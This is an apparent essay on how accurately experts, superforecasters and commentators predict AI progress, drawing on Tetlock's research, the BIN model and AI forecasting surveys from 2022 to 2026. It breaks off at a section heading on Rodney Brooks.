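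Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. They narrowly beat the chimp and sometimes the extrapolation rule. Hedgehogs did much worse than the chimp, and their confidence is enough to explain why. On a question with three outcomes, a forecaster who is always certain has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to get a better Brier score than the chimp, which gives each outcome a one-third probability.

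Foxes also changed their minds more than hedgehogs when events surprised them. To measure this, Tetlock asked some experts beforehand how likely an event was if their own view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. From those answers, he could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much their confidence should change. Suppose someone is 80% sure that AI progress has stalled, and gives a certain benchmark a 10% chance of being beaten this year if they are right and a 50% chance if they are wrong. If it is beaten, their confidence should drop to 44%. According to Collins, foxes moved an average of 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%, which in this example would leave the fox at 59% confidence and the hedgehog at 73%. In some of Tetlock's exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after a result that should have made them less so.

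A hedgehog doesn't necessarily lean toward optimism or pessimism overall. Slate Star Codex gives the example of an economist who thinks government intervention is always bad, and so predicts disaster for every interventionist policy and success for every other kind. Over an even mix of policies, this economist may look neither optimistic nor pessimistic. Someone who expects open AI models to do good and closed ones to do harm could look just as balanced. To detect these biases, a grader would have to score forecasts about interventionist policies separately from those about other policies, and forecasts about open models separately from those about closed ones.

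### Boomsters and doomsters

Tetlock had his own optimist–pessimist dimension, running from "boomsters" to "doomsters". It mostly concerns the outcomes people expect. A typical doomster thought the world was running out of resources, while a typical boomster thought people would find substitutes. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock explains that a hedgehog can be either a boomster or a doomster. Hedgehogs share a reliance on a single big idea.

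In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, Tetlock writes that "what experts think matters far less than how they think." In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Gardner apply this to optimists and pessimists, writing that the difference between them didn't separate the good forecasters from the bad ones.

Tetlock's finding doesn't show that a lean toward optimism or pessimism is harmless when held thoughtfully. His questions covered many countries over two decades, and things went well in some places and badly in others, so neither lean had a steady advantage. In a single subject over a few years, one of them can easily be more accurate. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares political scientists by subfield, and even the least pessimistic group, those who study American politics, overstated the probability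 of negative events by almost 20 percentage points. An error of that size by itself adds about 0.04 to a Brier score, compared with a total score of 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. AI is also a single subject, and the years since 2022 are a short period, so a boomster or doomster about AI may well have a good record for reasons unrelated to judgment.

### What forecasters say after a miss

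When Tetlock asked experts whose forecasts had failed what they now thought, many gave an explanation that left their original view intact. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* describes the same response among supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq after nobody found the weapons they had predicted. Some said the weapons would still turn up, and others said it had been more prudent to overestimate Saddam Hussein than to underestimate him. The table lists the main defences, with invented examples about AI.

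| Defence | AI example | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I said AGI by 2026 if spending kept doubling, and it didn't." | The forecaster stated the condition in advance, and it clearly failed. |
| An outside shock intervened | "AI would have replaced call centres by now without the chip shortage." | Seldom, because an unconditional forecast should already allow for shocks. |
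| It almost happened | "That agent would have caused a disaster if an engineer hadn't noticed." | Independent evidence shows how close it came. |
| Only the timing was off | "Most coding jobs will still go, just in 2029 and not 2026." | The original forecast gave the later date a fair probability. |
| Nobody can predict this | "AI is too chaotic for one miss to mean anything." | The forecaster gave wide ranges and claims no credit for hits. |
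| It was the right mistake | "I overstated the danger of that model, but understating it would have been worse." | It defends a precaution and not the stated probability. |
| It was bad luck | "I gave it 90%, and this was the one time in ten." | About nine in ten of the forecaster's other 90% forecasts came true. |

All of these defences can be true, so they are hard to argue with one at a time. The "right mistake" defence matters most for outcome forecasts about AI. It can be sensible to prepare for a catastrophe with a 5% chance if it would be terrible enough, but that doesn't justify saying the chance is 40%. A person who says 40% to make others act has given up accuracy for influence, and readers should discount the number as a forecast.

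Forecasters who use the "almost happened" defence should apply it in both directions. A pessimist who counts an AI accident that nearly happened should also count the accidents that did happen but nearly didn't. In Tetlock's research, foxes were more willing than hedgehogs to consider near misses that counted against their own views.

Graders can also rescore a record by counting events that nearly happened as if they had. Tetlock and colleagues tried this on forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists had done better than generalists, and their advantage grew when the graders pretended that Iran had got the bomb before 2022, but disappeared when the graders pretended that there had been a nuclear war. So giving credit for near misses can favour either side, depending on which near misses the grader accepts.

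Many experts remembered giving a higher probability to what happened than they actually had, which makes these defences easier to believe, though Collins notes that foxes were less prone to this error. A commentator's account of what they predicted therefore can't replace the dated original.

### The Good Judgment Project

*Expert Political Judgment* showed that some people forecast better than others, but not whether anyone could be taught to. In 2011 the research agency of the US intelligence community, IARPA, began a four-year tournament to find out. Five university-based groups recruited their own forecasters and sent in daily probabilities on hundreds of world events, and IARPA graded them with the Brier score. One early question was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. (It didn't.)

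Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won easily. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) records that it consistently outperformed the other groups two years in a row, after which IARPA stopped funding the others. In a masterclass that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock recalled that his group had passed IARPA's fourth-year target in the first year.

The organisers also ran experiments, randomly assigning volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams. The training took about an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where they could, and watch for common biases, including overconfidence and excess caution. The organisers warned the teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously.

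At the end of each year, the organisers named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together. Slate Star Codex fairly points out that every group has a top 2%, so the title doesn't identify a natural kind of person. But luck alone can't explain their scores, since the correlation between accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept the title in the second.

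AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* illustrates the scores with two examples. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time would have had a Brier score of 0.16 on the scale used here, about the middle of the field. Someone who says 93% and is right 93% of the time would have scored 0.07, close to the best superforecasters.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, checked calibration on 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and most of that gap came from the most confident forecasts. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and overconfidence fell to 1 point among people who had both training and a team. Confidence and accuracy rose together as more information came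 in.

These volunteers did much better than the experts in the 2005 study, who were persistently overconfident. To explain this, Moore and colleagues point out that the experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability, little practice and no prompt feedback. Most people who comment on AI in public work under the same conditions. Their overconfidence may come as much from these conditions as from their character.

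### Bias, information and noise

A commentator's forecasts over ten years might be poor because the person leans toward optimism or pessimism, knows little, or gives numbers that vary for no good reason. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents the BIN model, which measures how much each of these contributes. The model's bias term represents the lean.

They explain information, bias and noise with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%. One who sees the first toss should say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head, and this variation is *information* because it tracks the outcome. A third wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and says 36%, which is *bias*. A fourth watches an unrelated toss by mistake and says 0% or 50% depending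 on how it lands, which is *noise*. Over many games, their Brier scores would be 0.19, 0.125, 0.20 and 0.25, in that order. Noise worsens the score far more than bias here, and the noisy forecaster would do better to ignore the toss.

For real questions, the model supposes that every event depends on a hidden total of all the evidence for and against it, Z*, and happens if the total is above zero. The forecaster has an impression of that total, Z. Then

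bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]

information = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

Bias is how much too high or too low a forecaster's impressions are on average. Information is how closely those impressions move with the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise is the remaining movement. In the model, forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for them.

Before estimating anything, Satopää and colleagues restated every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. A tendency to expect change could then show up as bias.

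They applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The table shows how much each part contributed to the lower error of the better group, as a percentage of the Brier score that the model expects for the comparison group. (The percentages therefore don't add up exactly to the observed drop.)

| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
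| Individuals: untrained vs trained | 0.21 vs 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained people: alone vs in teams | 0.19 vs 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams vs superforecasters | 0.14 vs 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals vs superforecasters | 0.19 vs 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise made the largest contribution every time. Lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals, lower bias for about a third, and better information for the rest. The organisers designed the training to remove biases, but it worked almost entirely by making people's forecasts less erratic. Among the experimental treatments, only teamwork clearly reduced bias. Satopää and colleagues also estimated that removing all noise from an ordinary group's forecasts would cut its error by roughly 50%, removing all bias would cut it by about 25%, and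 supplying the missing information would remove the last 25%.

Untrained individuals still had a substantial bias toward expecting change, which happened on about 19% of the questions. By the model's estimate, a person with their bias, no noise and no knowledge beyond the base rate would have put the chance of change at 33%. Superforecasters had almost no bias in either direction.

If noise matters more than bias, a few bad forecasts are weak evidence of a lean, because random error often produces two or three misses in the same direction. Correcting for a lean will also have a limited effect, because the random error remains. Averaging is a better remedy for noise. If ten forecasters make independent random errors, the average of their forecasts has a tenth of the noise variance. But averaging doesn't reduce a lean they all share, so bias accounts for more of the error in a group's combined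 forecast than in its members' forecasts.

There are two reasons not to apply the 50/25/25 split to permanent pessimists and optimists. First, the split describes typical volunteers, whereas a person who gives the same answer to every question has no noise and no information, so all their avoidable error comes from bias and ignorance. Second, the model estimates one bias for a whole group. If half the members always expected AI to move too fast and the other half always expected it to move too slowly, their biases would cancel out, and the model would estimate zero bias and count the differences between them as noise. Satopää and colleagues concede that the noise term could include systematic effects they left out, although their tests on simulated data make them doubt that this explains the results. The problem seems more serious for AI, where opinion is so divided, than it was for Serbia's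 application to the EU.

Satopää and colleagues also found that about ten days before a question closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams because they pushed their forecasts for unlikely events too close to zero. The researchers suspect that the superforecasters were trying to come first. A prize for first place can reward gambling even under a proper scoring rule. Someone who believes 5% but says 0.5% gains slightly on every event that doesn't happen, and may finish first if none of them do.

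### How far the results apply to AI

Arguments about AI usually concern the next five to 50 years, but the BIN analysis used only questions that were open for 180 days or less. In another session of the masterclass (Edge, 2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. The tournament didn't test them much further out than that. In his earlier work on questions five years out, hardly anyone did much better than chance, and those who did couldn't beat simple extrapolation. This suggests comparing every forecast of how fast AI will progress with a simple continuation of the recent trend.

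Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so knowledge can improve some forecasts that far ahead. But the samples were small and the experts had little time to think. The researchers also chose outcomes that change slowly, with fewer than a quarter of cases changing in 25 years, whereas AI capability changes quickly.

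Long-range forecasts can also be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year, independent from year to year, amounts to a 63% chance over a century. Many people give much the same probability whatever the period. Slate Star Codex describes an experiment in which poor forecasters put the chance of a Korean war at about 15% whether the period was 5 or 15 years, while superforecasters gave a suitably lower chance for the shorter period. Someone who gives the same probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 as by 2060 needs a reason to think the danger ends in 2030.

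Another problem is that IARPA's questions favoured generalists. The agency picked a wide mix to measure general forecasting skill with as little specialist knowledge as possible. Change was also rare, so moving a forecast toward the status quo usually improved its score. In AI, where change has been common, the same habit could bias forecasts toward slow progress. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the mathematics gold medal is consistent with that. Tetlock and colleagues, however, expected experts on nuclear proliferation to overstate its risk, because a greater danger makes their subject more important. People who study AI risk, or sell AI, have similar incentives.

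Finally, the project's forecasters were volunteers who had sat through about two hours of tests and exercises and knew they would be scored. Because training was randomly assigned, volunteers with and without it were equally keen, so keenness can't explain the difference between them. But this doesn't show that an hour's training would change a person who has built a career on one message, and such people are unlikely to take part. Tetlock and Gardner point out in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that a famous pundit who enters a tournament against ordinary people can at best tie, because everyone already expects the pundit to win. Tetlock had noticed in 2005 that the media prize the tenacity that wins arguments, a trait that tended to go with worse forecasts. If that holds for AI, the best-known commentators on both sides are probably worse forecasters than the experts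 he studied.

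## How groups of forecasters have done on AI since 2022

Tetlock's experts mostly forecast politics and economics. Since 2022, several organisations have asked large groups of specialists, superforecasters and enthusiasts to forecast AI developments by specific dates, and enough of these questions have resolved to show how the groups did. They generally expected AI capability to grow more slowly than it did. It is less clear whether they tend to underestimate AI progress or all misjudged the same trend.

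### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a mathematics gold medal. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were superforecasters and others were domain experts, who specialised in one of the risks discussed, such as AI, climate change or nuclear war. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

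Four of the AI results surprised both groups. They were the gold medal and AI systems' scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to each outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
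|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying each group's probabilities puts the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts. This calculation assumes the results were independent, but the same advances in language models raised all four, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four.

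Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. This is probably partly because the superforecasters did better on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

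The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on green technology.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, which kept to their trends. AI benchmark scores changed quickly, and a rule that predicted no change would have done very badly on them. The participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

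The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but taking the median can do little to correct an error that most of them shared, such as the one on AI. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks such as extinction.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. The 421 respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely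 bad outcome, such as human extinction. Of all large groups, this is the one that one would most expect to lean towards fast progress and bad outcomes.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
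| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Most of the median benchmark forecasts were close to the actual results. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests, based on respondents' written reasons, that some judged the tasks to be hard without extending the benchmark's past trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because those would suggest their models could carry out serious cyberattacks. On SWE-bench, the median was 7 points too high.

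The FrontierMath median is less impressive than it looks in the table. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. The early answers were about 30 points too low and the later ones about 10 points too high, but the median of all the answers was within a point of the actual result.

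The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems. Other models available at the time might have scored higher. In May 2025, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* reported that a model given 32 hours had already passed the median human expert on the average of five tasks.

The half of respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the half who expected it later. The two halves were about equally accurate. On a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, the first half averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second half 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore couldn't show which half was right about human-level AI. Some people who expect human-level AI later also expect benchmark scores to climb quickly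 but doubt that high scores bring it much closer, so a year of fast benchmark progress doesn't count against their view.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, with an average of 81%. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because the 130 or so people who gave a range for Cybench were all forecasting the same number. If Cybench scores had stalled, most of them would have been wrong together.

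On revenue, only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the result, and the median forecast was about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting point. It listed the three companies' combined annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the correct starting point would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, so people who were unusually bullish about AI still underestimated sales.

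The forecasters overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of about three. Some expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political issue in 2025, which didn't happen. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, so this error may be weak evidence of how they think.

Survey respondents also forecast the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. Their median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which it also did. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could resolve.) The Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each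 time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. Despite their dark views of AI's future, respondents underestimated the last of these risks because they doubted that a model could give much help to someone with only basic training in biology.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys the same people every month, so anyone can later compare their forecasts with events and with their own earlier answers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers the second survey, lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy organisations. When forecasting quantities, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and many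 explain their reasons.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. A median can therefore hide a lot of both. The white paper also reports that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting about superintelligence.

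AI has since exceeded several of the panel's forecasts for 2026. In a survey open from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader's comment under that post points out that there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. Solving a few more problems therefore raises the score a lot, but the forecasts were still much too low.

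In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate, here 80%. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was already within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts for the end of the year.

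Todd (2026), a writer who was one of the panellists, compares the FrontierMath and revenue forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He recalls forecasting a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

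The later FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable with the forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so part of the rise to 94% could be due to better questions. But the 40% score came before the update, and it already beat Todd's forecast a year early.

The LEAP survey asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the description of AI progress up to then. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average answer was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different quantities. Someone sure that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to vote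 for "rapid", so it would be a mistake to score the 23% in 2030 as a probability of rapid progress.

### Mathematics in 2026

The largest gap between forecast and result is in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

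Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this, in July 2025. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, about the distribution of prime numbers, that November. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

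An honest forecaster could have given a median of 2054 and still thought a solution by the end of 2026 possible, but not likely. A forecaster who spread the first 50% of their probability evenly over the 30 years from 2025 to 2054 would have given it about a 3% chance.

In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel answered a more precise question about when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

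In their written reasons, forecasters who gave high probabilities cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert quoted the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. The apparent solution to Navier–Stokes, which turned out to be the problem DeepMind meant, came some 20 months after the company's statement. DeepMind seems to have given the better forecast in this case, despite its commercial interest.

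Many low forecasters relied on a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, close to the median expert's 10% and 20%. Not everyone reasoned this way, but someone who expected no speedup in mathematics from AI would have given about the same near-term forecasts as the median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster says the Millennium question hadn't felt harder than the others, but that only people's accuracy would show whether it was.

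Some of the low forecasts are easier to defend. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, and many forecasters took this to rule out 2027 and perhaps 2030 whatever AI achieved, so their forecasts were partly about the Clay institute's procedures. But the question's wording was "solve or substantially assist in solving", and AI had done that with a year to spare. LEAP also records many people who doubted that current methods could ever produce the new concepts such a proof would need.

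### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared the groups' forecasts over the preceding 18 months. By this account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly the only ones who overestimated it. A reader would have done well to assume that whatever the company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

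A wait of six to 18 months means that things took up to three times as long as the leaders promised, which matters to anyone planning around the date, though Todd calls the error small. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress, and the figure for its error is firmer. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months.

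Todd also published a self-assessment, which covered five formal forecasts with enough evidence to judge. Three were inside or on course for the predicted range, though one of them, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, may turn out too high. The other two, on FrontierMath and programming, predicted much slower progress than actually occurred. Of the looser predictions in an article from March 2025, Todd counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow.

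Todd is unusually open about his own errors, but he chose the questions used in the comparison. He had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and a finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress supports that argument. Many of the questions are about benchmarks, where progress was fastest. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

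The company leaders' place in the ranking is the least certain. The panellists gave numbers on fixed questions, while the leaders mostly made remarks in interviews and essays, so someone has to decide which remarks count as forecasts and what would make them true. The ranking of experts above superforecasters is better supported, because the tournament's four AI results show the same order. But the two groups give similar forecasts on most questions in LEAP's surveys, and where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress.

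### A lean or a shared mistake about the trend

Benchmarks, time horizons and mathematical proofs all depend on how fast the same few models improve. Someone who is wrong about that will be wrong on all of them in the same direction, even without a lasting bias in that direction. Todd explains the misses in this way. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or slow to the earlier rate. Many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the two, and the faster rate continued.

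Todd also made a mistake in reading benchmark scores. At low scores, progress tends to multiply the score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who adds two points each time will expect 10% to become 12%, when the trend leads to 20%. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and making more accurate forecasts afterwards.

Old starting figures also pushed forecasts too low. AI Digest's revenue question used a number that was four months out of date. Its SWE-bench question began with a best score of 55%, though o3 soon raised that to 71.7%. LEAP's time-horizon question started from 1.5 hours just before METR published a result twice as long. When a quantity doubles within months, forecasters who apply a sensible growth rate to an old figure will still guess too low.

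The best evidence against a general lean is that the same people erred in the other direction on other subjects. Superforecasters expected hydrogen to be 40% cheaper than it turned out to be, and carbon capture to be 32 times larger, which they would not have done if they thought all technology disappoints. The domain experts' errors are weaker evidence, because the experts who forecast green technology were presumably not the ones who forecast AI. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue, overestimated public concern, and erred in both directions on benchmarks.

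An older tournament shows the same mixture within AI. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with cash prizes, and 69 of them had resolved by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) restated the questions so that a higher answer always meant faster progress, and found no bias overall. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that error.

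That record has weaknesses as a measure of AI progress. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that do little AI work, and the number of papers posted in six months can depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts were also poor, only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Still, the errors don't suggest that forecasters always expected too little progress. Open Philanthropy also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. Most of the questions in both studies resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after. The very large underestimates of revenue came later, so the direction of error on economic questions seems to have changed over time.

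The case that forecasters lean slow rests on how long they have underestimated AI capabilities. People who misjudge a trend should correct their forecasts once they have seen the results. The tournament's participants were too low in 2022, LEAP's experts were too low on programming in late 2025, and in the spring of 2026 the time horizon reached or nearly reached all of the panel's medians within three weeks. The panellists had had plenty of warning by then. Forecasters who expect growth to slow to its old rate, and expect the same again each year after it doesn't, are leaning slow in practice even if they have a respectable reason every time.

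On this evidence, the groups have underestimated progress in AI capability since 2022, most clearly on benchmarks and mathematics, but they don't underestimate progress in technology in general or in everything to do with AI. The superforecasters' extra caution looks like their habit of expecting the status quo to continue, which served them well in geopolitics. This caution doesn't look permanent, because in the spring of 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

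## Grading individuals known for predicting doom or boom

Grading individual commentators raises the same problem as grading company leaders: someone has to pick the forecasts out of their essays and interviews, which leaves plenty of room to go easy on people one agrees with. The best protection is to settle on a few questions beforehand and ask the same ones about everybody:

- Did the person give a date?
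- Could the wording have failed?
- Who did the grading?
- Did the errors fall mostly in one direction, on speed or on outcome?
- Did the definition or the date move afterwards?

| Person | Known for expecting | Dated claims that could fail | Graded by | Direction of known errors | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks | Slow progress in robots and cars | Many, mostly "no earlier than" | Himself | Mostly too fast | Definitions loosened in both directions |
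| Gary Marcus | Little from language models | Some | Himself, and AI models | Too slow on mathematics, too gloomy about investment | "Falling valuations" became "peak bubble" |
| Elon Musk | Very fast progress | Many | Critics | Too fast | Dates repeatedly moved back |
| Ray Kurzweil | Very fast progress | Many | Himself, and outsiders | Too fast | Best-known date unchanged |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | AGI by 2027 | Many | Outsiders | Good on technology, poor on politics | Main date still open |
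| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Human extinction from AI | Few | Critics and defenders | Early claims too fast | Disowned the early claims |
| Paul Ehrlich | Famine and shortage | Many | Critics, and a bet | Outcomes too bad | Kept the thesis after the dates passed |

These labels describe only a forecaster's record on the subjects it covers. Someone whose errors are all in the same direction may have reasoned carefully from a mistaken premise, and may do much better on another subject.

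### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

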